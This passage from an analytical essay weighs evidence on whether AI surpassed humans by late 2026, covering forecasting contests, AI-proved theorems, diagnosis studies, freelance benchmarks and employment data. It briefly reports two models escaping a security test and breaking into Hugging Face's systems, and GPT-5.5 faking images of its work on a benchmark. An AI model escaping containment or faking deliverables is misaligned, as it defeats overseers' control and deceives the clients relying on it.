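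Smith had suggested something similar a year before. He wrote that talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart, normal person when talking about where to have lunch. It may be impossible to be much better than a fairly smart person at choosing lunch.

The claim is hard to test in general because nobody knows how to measure how far people are from the best possible intelligence, but it is easier to assess for particular tasks. According to AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, a machine might have little room to beat us if the task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that nothing could do it well. But people are not very good at recognising either case. They had studied chess for centuries, yet programs turned out to play far better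 than any of them.

Chaos theory gives the clearest examples of tasks that are too hard for any intelligence. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially into a large error about the future. If the error doubles every $\tau$ days, starts at $\varepsilon$, and makes the forecast useless when it reaches $\Delta$, the forecast is useful for

$$t = \tau \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon} \text{ days.}$$

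If errors double every two days, measurements twice as precise extend a forecast by two days. Extending it by twenty days would require measurements about a thousand times as precise, and no amount of thinking can replace them.

This limit is real, but people may be a long way from it. Weather is the textbook example of a chaotic system, and meteorologists had spent decades improving their models. In 2023 Google DeepMind's program GraphCast still beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of the measures its developers checked, up to ten days ahead. GraphCast learns patterns from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics.

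Sosin argues that progress is limited by missing facts rather than a lack of ability. He pictures human knowledge as sparse facts, with reasoning filling the gaps between them. Reasoning can achieve a lot in coding, mathematics and most administrative work, because the rules are consistent and anyone can check the answer. Sébastien, in *The limit of intelligence is contact with reality*, summarises Sosin's view that in biology, materials and economies, somebody still has to run the experiment or build the prototype. A smarter scientist can't deduce how a new drug will affect a liver if nobody has collected the necessary data.

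AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind program, is evidence both for and against this. It predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, most of which no laboratory had measured, so reasoning replaced a vast number of experiments in biology. But it learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about half a century, and would have been useless without them. So discoveries still need facts, but a better reasoner may need far fewer new ones for each. Sosin himself expects AI to matter as much as the industrial revolution did, but not to transform the world overnight.

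### A test: forecasting world events

Narayanan and Kapoor based a testable prediction on the idea of a ceiling. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they wrote that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple tools. They think such forecasts have a lot of unavoidable error, and that skilled people already come close to the minimum.

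The usual scoring rule shows what unavoidable error means. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, where 1 means the event occurred and 0 means it did not, so lower scores are better. If the evidence supports a probability $p$ and a forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that a government will fall. A forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.22, and perfect judgement, which would say exactly 70%, improves that only to 0.21. But the 70% depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who had read every local newspaper might have good reason to say 90%, and could then expect a score of 0.09. An AI that reads far more than people do could therefore score better than the best possible forecast from the evidence people have.

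The best comparison comes from Metaculus, which asks a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. This was a statistical tie, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points a year earlier and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind the professionals, so the tie applies only to the best bots.

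In September 2026 a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Humans had taken the first two places in the previous Cup and an AI the third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are close to the best forecasters, though a year earlier he had argued that they couldn't compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, but he also cites a separate benchmark on which AI and skilled humans were statistically indistinguishable.

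The Cup is weaker evidence than the team comparison. It has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. It also rewards forecasting early and on every question, which is easier for a program than for someone with a job. *AI forecasting in 2026* shows that a rank can mislead. One bot finished 37th out of 551 entrants in the summer 2025 Cup, but it was also 37th among the 51 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

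Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has barely held so far. The bots have caught up with trained people but have not clearly passed them. If both are near the limit of what anyone can predict, their scores should stay about level, whereas if AI is still improving, the bots should soon be well ahead. The small change between spring and summer 2026 could be due to chance, so it does not show which is happening.

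The contests also leave out much of what makes forecasting useful. A bot can answer a thousand questions in an afternoon, far more than ten professionals can, so it may be much more useful than they are even if it is only equally accurate. And people who want power don't need to predict an election very accurately if they can change the result.

### Copying, tacit knowledge and robots

Smith argues in Noahpinion that even if Chollet is right about individual minds, AI could bring large gains because it combines human-style reasoning with the ordinary strengths of computers.

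One of those strengths is copying. The number of human minds depends on how many children people have, while a company can run more AI agents by building more data centres. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture land in any city. A million copies of a good engineer could do a great deal of engineering even if none of them was better than the best human. They would still have to wait for the same permits and patients, so copying answers Chollet's argument better than Teslo's.

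AI could also gather *tacit knowledge*, the skills people use but can't write down. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chip factories that are so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Smith says nobody fully knows how Zeiss does it, because the method is countless small tricks spread among its employees. Refining rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, depends on similar tricks, which Chinese firms have built up over four decades. If a rival fitted its workers with smart glasses and its plant with sensors, an AI could study the recordings, suggest small changes, and learn from the results. This would produce the kind of new facts Sosin thinks reasoning alone can't supply.

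Smith also suspects that much of the world follows what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but not too chaotic for a machine to use. Human language is his main example. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind it with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone finding such rules. Economies or superheated gases might follow cloud laws too. GraphCast's success at forecasting the weather makes this more plausible, but it learned from decades of detailed records, which few other fields have.

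Robots are the most direct answer to the weak-links argument, because they would let AI do physical work too. In the table above, an economy that automated its thinking work and then most of its physical work would move from the 33% row towards the 95% row, which would matter far more than any improvement in thinking alone. Smith points out that better batteries have made robots more practical, and that a large data centre could control a robot the size of an ant. But somebody has to build the robots, and robots will not make voters accept new housing or patients recover faster. If the work that only people can do shrinks gradually, the gap could last for decades and then close quickly as the last weak links disappear.

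Weak links offer much less protection against harm. Jones warns that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damaging a single link can stop everything that depends on it. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. Perfecting every piece of software might add only 2% to the economy, but a bank whose software stops working can't make payments.

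## Whether AI is already smarter than people

The gap cannot begin until AI is demonstrably smarter than people. By December 2026, AI had overtaken the best human experts at some of the hardest thinking anyone does, so the gap had begun by the least demanding definition of "smarter". Stricter definitions require AI to be better than top experts at virtually every cognitive task, or to do most ordinary jobs from start to finish without help, and AI did not meet either standard.

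### Six months of mathematics

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, because a computer can check the results. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 1946 estimate of how many pairs of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that no language model had settled even a somewhat famous problem before then. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November 2026.

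The Jacobian conjecture, which was settled in July, is the easiest of these results to picture. It concerns formulas that move every point in space to a new position, using only addition and multiplication. Around each point, such a formula stretches or shrinks space by some factor, called the Jacobian determinant. If the factor isn't zero, points close together land in different places. Points further apart might still land in the same place, just as two cars on different levels of a spiral ramp can be directly above the same spot on the ground. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that this never happens if the factor is the same non-zero number everywhere.

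Alpöge, who later released the Riemann proof, used Claude to find a formula that breaks Keller's rule. Its factor is −2 everywhere, so it doubles the volume of every shape and mirrors the shape. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that it still sends three different points to the same place. People had tried and failed to find such a formula for 87 years, but anyone who has it can check it by calculating the factor and putting in the three points.

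Harder results followed. In August Claude found a "complex structure" on the six-dimensional sphere. Mathematicians had been looking for one since 1947, and an influential 1996 paper had declared it impossible. In September mathematicians at OpenAI directed 10,000 AI agents that settled the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, according to Kakaes in *Transformation*.

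On 24 November OpenAI released a proof about how fast a computer can multiply two large tables of numbers, the main calculation inside AI models. For tables with $n$ rows and columns, the school method takes about $n^3$ steps. Decades of work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true limit to be 2. The proof puts the limit at exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier described that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For tables with 10,000 rows, that would turn a trillion steps into about a billion, though constant factors could make the practical saving much smaller. The proof also shows that no possible method can do better, which a lucky example could not establish.

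Informed people did not expect this so soon. Williams reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. These are a famous set of problems that includes Riemann and Navier-Stokes. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October the mathematician Terence Tao thought the Riemann hypothesis was beyond current AI and suggested that people and AI together might make progress around 2050. According to Howlett in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, Claude had already tried the problem that summer and failed, although it made progress on a related one. The proof came about three months after that failure.

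The Riemann proof is the most impressive of these results but not the best evidence of what AI can do alone. According to a November instalment of Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the proof seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent results. Alpöge wrote, however, that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

### What AI mathematics still lacks

In August the security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author argued in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) that AI was far less capable than experienced academic mathematicians. It had found counterexamples to statements people were trying to prove, and it had applied known techniques where no expert had thought to. The unit distance result, for example, used ideas from algebraic number theory, and they thought a specialist in that field would probably have found the result if they had looked for it. They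 had not yet seen an AI build a substantial new theory to solve a problem.

The Riemann hypothesis looked like a good test of this. In March, Tao had said a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. But according to Zador, mathematicians have so far seen no sign that the proof depended on a new type of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's, which searched far more chess moves than any person could. Torres cites a number theorist who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

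Schneier and his co-author may therefore still be right that AI has not built a new theory, but this matters less than it seemed to in August, because recombining known ideas settled the problem that experts most expected to need something new. This judgement is provisional, since nobody has yet understood all 17 million lines of the proof.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician in London who has championed Lean, told Roytburg in July that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. AI no longer had that limitation four months later. He also said that machines were "abysmal" at asking mathematical questions, and that the ones they asked were all boring, obviously true or obviously false. The 2026 results don't contradict this, because people had posed all the famous problems that AI solved.

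AI is also bad at explaining what it has found. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and one expert called the paper on the six-dimensional sphere "so poorly written that it will take a while to check". McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Buzzard said after the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians care a great deal about this weakness, but it isn't a reason to think the gap has not begun. An AI that discovered how to break a bank's encryption would be just as dangerous to the bank if it couldn't explain its method clearly.

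### Comparisons with experts

In most professions, a computer can't check whether an answer is right, so researchers test AI and human experts on cases with known answers. *Building Medical Superintelligence* describes one such comparison, which Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

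The physicians did worse on the very hard cases, but the AI did not. Rare diseases are hard to diagnose for a generalist who has never seen them, but probably much easier for a model trained on text about nearly all of them. A hospital would send many of these patients to a specialist, so the physicians' 36% understates what doctors achieve together.

The simulation also leaves out part of a doctor's work, because somebody has already examined the patient and written down the findings. A real doctor has to notice that the patient is confused, feel the abdomen, and decide which of five complaints to pursue. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, argues that results on such tests rarely predict how well an AI will do in real settings. One reason is that a system can reach the right answer by relying on irrelevant cues. In 2018 researchers reported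 that a program for judging skin lesions had partly learned to look for rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. Another reason is that the questions, or similar ones, may have been in the training data. The New England Journal, for example, prints its cases with the answers.

The second objection can't apply to the open problems in mathematics, since nobody had the answers. It does justify giving the diagnosis study less weight than the proofs, but the study is still good evidence that AI is much better than a generalist at reasoning from written findings to a diagnosis.

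AI may also have become better than experts at finding mistakes. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. In forecasting, the best AI teams have only matched professionals.

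### Whole jobs

AI does much worse when it has to complete paid work by itself. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests this with 240 projects that freelancers had done on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and typically took a professional 11.5 hours. The AI gets the client's instructions and files, and human reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

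When the index appeared in October 2025, the best AI completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 16.1%, about twice as many as the next model, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. Part of the rise came from a larger budget, since Fable could spend up to $150 per project and the other models only $50. US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, but Fable would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest. More capable models have come out since, so the figure for December is probably higher.

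Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, gave AI models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). It judged the results by the standards it expects of people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller attempt, AI failed every task that one Epoch researcher gave it.

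A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI could replace two-thirds of the staff. A research plan that meets two-thirds of its requirements may be useful as a draft, but somebody still has to supply the missing third. Small errors also add up over a long job. If an AI gets each step right with probability $p$, and the job needs $n$ correct steps in a row, it succeeds with probability

$$p^n.$$

If the AI gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes 60% of ten-step jobs but only 8% of fifty-step jobs. At 99%, it completes 90% of ten-step jobs and 61% of fifty-step jobs. An agent that notices its own mistakes can do much better. In the July test, a second AI inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. The Center for AI Safety thinks this is how the extra budget improved the work.

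Task length is not the main obstacle for AI. In February, *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (Smith, 2026) listed working on one task for a long time as something AI couldn't do until recently, and the Navier-Stokes result shows how much AI had improved at this by September. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, but 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold across the varied projects in the Remote Labor Index.

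### Why the profile is so uneven

The contrast between the Riemann proof and the failed freelance projects probably has a lot to do with how easily the work can be checked. Lean immediately checks whether a step is valid, so an AI can try thousands of approaches and keep what works. An AI making an animation has no program that can check whether the client will like it.

When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human reviewers with AI, the AI reviewers overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. To judge a project fairly, a reviewer has to open it in the right professional software and look at it as a paying client would, which is what the AI workers were bad at. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the model itself.

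AI ability is also uneven within a single field. Mitchell describes a test in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 190. In 2025 every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on these problems than on the originals.

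Those models are now old, and newer ones may well count the kiwis correctly. Mitchell's more lasting point is that one skill is a good guide to similar skills in people but not in AI. If a person can prove the Riemann hypothesis, we can safely assume they can also do arithmetic and follow instructions. As Williams puts it, AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A proof by an AI is therefore weak evidence of the many abilities that nobody has tested.

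### The claim that superintelligence is already here

Some people think AI is already smarter than humans. In his February essay, Smith argued that AI doesn't have to think as people do to outdo them, just as a submarine doesn't have to paddle its fins to go faster than a fish. He wrote then that people were "arguably" no longer the most intelligent things on the planet, and by July he was certain. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) makes a narrower claim in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. He expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest of mental endeavours.

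OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further on a podcast on 25 July, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity". In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge defined the singularity as the point when machines become more intelligent than people and start improving themselves, so quickly that people can no longer predict or control what happens. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, reply that current AI is neither more intelligent than people nor improving itself. Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. Riemer and Peter point out that the network inside a model is fixed once training ends, so the models were the same after the break-in and had learned nothing from it.

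Riemer and Peter are right that no deployed model was rewriting itself. But each generation of a company's models can still help improve the next, and that slower loop would be enough for a takeoff. They also think it makes no sense to ask whether people or machines are more intelligent, because the two can't be ranked on a single scale. This seems less convincing. People can compare the two one task at a time, and an AI that did better at nearly every task would be smarter in any sense that mattered to the people it outperformed.

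By that standard, Smith's and Altman's claims are premature, because the best AI tested in July did acceptable work on only one in six freelance projects. Smith acknowledged in February that AI lacked long-term memory and couldn't learn on the fly, although he expected developers to solve both problems.

### Patel's argument that slow adoption is an excuse

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Christiano, thinks AI has had a surprisingly small effect on the economy mostly because it can't learn on the job. Narayanan and Kapoor would attribute the small effect to slow adoption. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel calls that explanation "cope" for missing abilities.

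Patel borrows an argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes that skilled immigrants find a place in the economy immediately, so an AI with the same abilities should too. The AI should be easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes and share what it learned with every other copy. A firm with one good AI worker could also copy it, which would avoid the risk of a bad hire. Patel reasons that if AI could do what office workers do, firms would be spending trillions of dollars a year on it, since they pay those workers tens of trillions.

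Patel illustrates what is missing by describing a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had spent time deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. The AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses why people are useful. He argues that it isn't worth building a separate training programme for each small task, such as reading slides prepared the way one particular laboratory prepares them. A person can learn such a task from a colleague's remark, and most jobs involve a hundred of them a day. He adds that AI companies pay heavily to train models on particular programs such as Excel, which would be largely pointless if they expected the models to learn on the job soon.

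This argument greatly affects how long we should expect the gap to last. If Patel is right, $S$ has not yet arrived in the sense that matters for the economy. Ordinary life in 2026 is then what we should expect from AI that can't do most jobs, and it is almost no evidence of how long life would stay normal once AI could do them. The immigrant comparison suggests that it wouldn't be long. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, 2026 is uneventful because it comes early in a delay that may last decades. People who cite 2026 as proof that smarter-than-human AI changes little are assuming that the AI that proves theorems can also do office work.

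The comparison with immigrants is too strong, though. Foreign doctors often spend years requalifying before they can practise, and driverless taxis can do a whole job but still need permission in each city. People can also ignore abilities AI already has. Most ChatGPT users didn't use reasoning models until ChatGPT began selecting them automatically.

The figures behind Patel's revenue test have changed since he proposed it. In December 2025 he thought AI companies' revenue was about one ten-thousandth of what it would be if AI matched human workers. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd counted $100 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic together by July. If office workers earn $50 trillion a year, that is one five-hundredth of their pay. The share is still small, but customers increased their spending very quickly as the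 models improved, which fits Patel's view better than the idea of a fixed delay of decades.

The table compares some abilities that AI lacked in 2025 with what it could do a year later.

| Ability | In 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving major open theorems | Gold-medal standard in a school contest | Achieved |
| Completing varied paid projects | 2.5% acceptable | 16.1% acceptable in July |
| Carrying a skill over to similar tasks | Models failed when researchers added irrelevant details | Still uneven, with 65% on Epoch AI's own work |
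| Learning on the job | Missing, and Patel's main objection | Still missing in July, since models did not change while in use |

Patel expected the companies to release something they called continual learning during 2026, but thought it might take another five to ten years to match people. A reply below his essay argues that this could go much faster. If AI speeds up research enough, fifteen years of progress at the old rate might take three. Thousands of copies of an AI could also pool what they learn, so that together they master a new job sooner than a person would, even if each copy learns slowly. The reply allows that pooling wouldn't work for everything, since nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars for practice.

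### How to tell missing ability from slow adoption

Both explanations predict a normal-looking economy for now, but they disagree about several things that companies and researchers could observe.

| Observation | If AI lacks the ability | If adoption is slow |
|---|---|---|
| A willing employer gives AI real work | The work falls short | The work is good enough |
| New firms start with no old routines to change | They hire about as many people as older firms | They manage with far fewer people |
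| A model stays in use for years without an upgrade | Its value to customers soon levels off | Its value keeps rising as they reorganise |
| An AI and a new employee do the same job for three months | The employee improves much more | Both improve |
| Firms abandon AI projects | They blame errors and the time spent correcting them | They blame approvals, liability and staff resistance |

Epoch AI's experiment illustrates the first observation. Its staff study AI for a living and wanted to see how much of their work AI could do, so reluctance can't explain the 65%.

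Freelance work is another good place to look, because clients can switch to AI without reorganising anything or dismissing anyone. If AI can do a job, they don't post it. Upwork acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was affecting contracts of $500 or less, according to *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Entry-level projects fell by 29.3% in the first half of the year, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole. The general fall may have other causes, but clients seem quick to use AI for small jobs that it can do.

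Larger jobs have held up better. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study of 2.26 million Upwork contracts by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang, who found that demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by only about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study with Upwork, found larger budgets for projects related to AI. OpenAI has an interest in good news about jobs, but the result agrees with the Remote Labor Index, where AI failed at most projects. Those projects were worth an average of about $600, a little more than the jobs where Upwork noticed the damage.

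Missing ability does more than slow adoption to explain why AI hasn't taken over whole jobs in 2026. That could change quickly, and the three-month trial would be the best way to notice. Many tests give an AI an unfamiliar task and stop when it hands in the work, so they can't show whether it would do the job better by the twelfth week. For the trial, an employer could give an AI and a new recruit the same accounts, documents and manager, and have someone mark their work each week without knowing who did it.

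## How far ordinary life has changed so far

If AI can't yet do most whole jobs, most of the economy should still look ordinary, and in late 2026 it did. Official growth and employment figures would not have looked strange ten years earlier. Life has been much less normal for some groups, especially Americans in their early twenties looking for office work, but they are too few to move the national averages much.

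### Growth, productivity and unemployment

The American economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annualised rate assumes the quarter's pace lasts a full year, so output rose by about 1.1% between spring and summer. Growth varies a lot from quarter to quarter. It was only 0.2% at the end of 2025, and Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) gives an average of 3.1% since 1947. Businesses outside farming increased their output by 2.6% over the year to the third quarter, which is unremarkable.

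Economists would expect the effects of AI to appear in productivity, or output per hour of work. It rose by 2.4% over the same year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. American productivity growth has therefore returned to about its long-run average after a slow period. AI may have helped, but much of the period since 2019 came before AI was useful to most firms.

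Three figures in the same release are more unusual. Productivity at non-financial corporations rose by 5% over the year, and their profit on each unit of output rose by almost 19%. Workers' share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. We would expect something like this if firms were replacing workers with software and keeping the savings. But workers' share had been gradually falling since about 2000, so it could have reached a new low without AI.

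Unemployment stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% from March to October and then fell to 4.0%. November's loss of 6,000 jobs was not statistically significant, since the threshold is a monthly change of about 122,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). A bigger concern is that the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, so it would fall if AI made people give up looking. In October, 6 million people wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed, and 448,000 of them had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them. Neither number had changed much from September.

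Britain's figures were weaker. Its economy grew by 1.3% in 2025, and unemployment reached 5.2% at the end of that year, the highest for almost five years. The government had raised employers' payroll taxes and the minimum wage in April 2025, which could explain much of the rise in unemployment without AI.

### What firms and workers report

Most large surveys find that firms have adopted AI without changing much. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only about an hour and a half a week. More than 80% of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Executives may know less about AI's effects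 than about whether their firms use it, and they answered before the most capable models of 2026 came out.

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on how it is measured. In summer 2025 the US Census Bureau found that about one firm in ten was using AI to produce goods or services. That wording leaves out an accountant who uses a chatbot to write emails, and the survey counts a corner shop and a bank equally, as one firm each. Surveys of workers give much higher figures. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites estimates that close to half of American workers use AI.

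Few American workers say they have lost a job because of AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned from YouGov in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job this way since 2023. About 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement they connected with AI.

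The 3% amounts to fewer than 40 people, so the true share could easily be a percentage point higher or lower. People also don't always know why an employer let them go. The larger problem is that the figure leaves out jobs that firms never advertised, since nobody can report losing them.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors have the best data on those missing jobs. They use payroll records from ADP, which runs payroll for other firms, and follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. The study ranks occupations by *exposure* and divides them into five groups. Exposure is roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time.

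Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It rose by 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there was no general loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others ($0.89/1.10 \approx 0.81$). The shortfall had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

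The job shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations is easy to miss in national averages. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them were in these occupations. The shortfall therefore comes to little more than 1% of all jobs in the sample, spread over three and a half years.

The gap grew because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more of them. Fewer workers of all ages left their jobs after 2022, and among the young, departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in barely exposed ones. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, with no similar decline where people mostly used it to help with their own work.

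Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. ADP's clients tend to be larger than the average firm, and the gap in national surveys is smaller. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already moving differently around the pandemic. Education also complicates the comparison, because exposed jobs usually require a degree. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18% relative to the least exposed, but by only about 9% after an adjustment for education, and the smaller figure is barely distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt jobs for graduates, or AI may mostly affect the work graduates do, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

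Government records show a similar decline and give another reason to doubt that AI caused it. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) compares exposed industries with other industries, first for workers aged 22 to 24 and then for those aged 35 to 44. In the 21 states with long enough records, young workers in exposed industries had fallen behind by about 16% by the end of 2025. The same comparison for the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009 and their aftermaths shows declines of about 15% and 18%, which language models could not have caused.

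That result may simply mean that exposed industries stop hiring young people whenever business is uncertain. But the recent decline was as large as a recession usually brings, even though the United States had no recession between 2023 and 2025. In the earlier episodes, older workers in exposed industries lost jobs too, whereas this time their employment held steady or rose slightly. The recent decline was also larger than in most comparable periods without a recession. However, when Meng and Chen randomly reassigned the exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector, about one reassignment in eight produced a result at least as extreme, which is too many to rule out chance.

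Their second source, a monthly household survey that runs to September 2026, gives less stable results. The relative decline is about 12%, but it shrinks to 2% if every combination of occupation and state counts equally, however few people work in it.

Unemployment among new graduates is less alarming. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same household survey to study June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Their unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but weren't looking makes the rate almost two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

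This is compatible with the payroll study. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a shop manager counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data, but isn't counted among workers in AI-exposed occupations in Brynjolfsson's. Recent graduates are also a small part of a general household survey, so the survey could miss a modest increase.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. In 2025 they reported that chatbots had changed average earnings and hours by no more than about 1%. According to Meng and Chen, Humlum and Vestergaard's later work found no decline in early-career jobs that was specific to workplaces using AI. Comparing workplaces is a stronger design than comparing occupations, because it uses data on who adopted AI. But it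 can miss some effects, since a firm might also hire fewer people because its competitors have adopted AI or because it expects better AI soon. In France, firms with highly exposed jobs hired fewer young people on permanent contracts, but also ended fewer of those contracts.

Young Americans have very likely found it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI. AI is probably part of the reason, because the decline has kept growing and is larger in the kinds of work people hand over to AI. Nobody has yet shown how much of the decline it has caused.

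### Changes that averages hide

Software is the occupation where AI has changed daily work most. An earlier version of the payroll study found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak by July 2025. But the industry as a whole has not collapsed. The American information sector, which includes software publishers along with film and news, lost about 33,000 jobs between August and October 2026. Professional, scientific and technical firms, which include many computer consultancies, added the same number in October alone. Developers who kept their jobs often do very different work, since AI now writes much of the code they used to write and they spend more time checking it. Employment surveys don't show this change because the developers' occupation is still the same.

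Research is changing in similar ways. Meng and Chen disclose that they used two AI agents, Claude Code and Codex, to search the literature for their paper on AI and jobs, write its analysis code and draft some of its text. Meng and Chen would still be counted as researchers in any official statistics.

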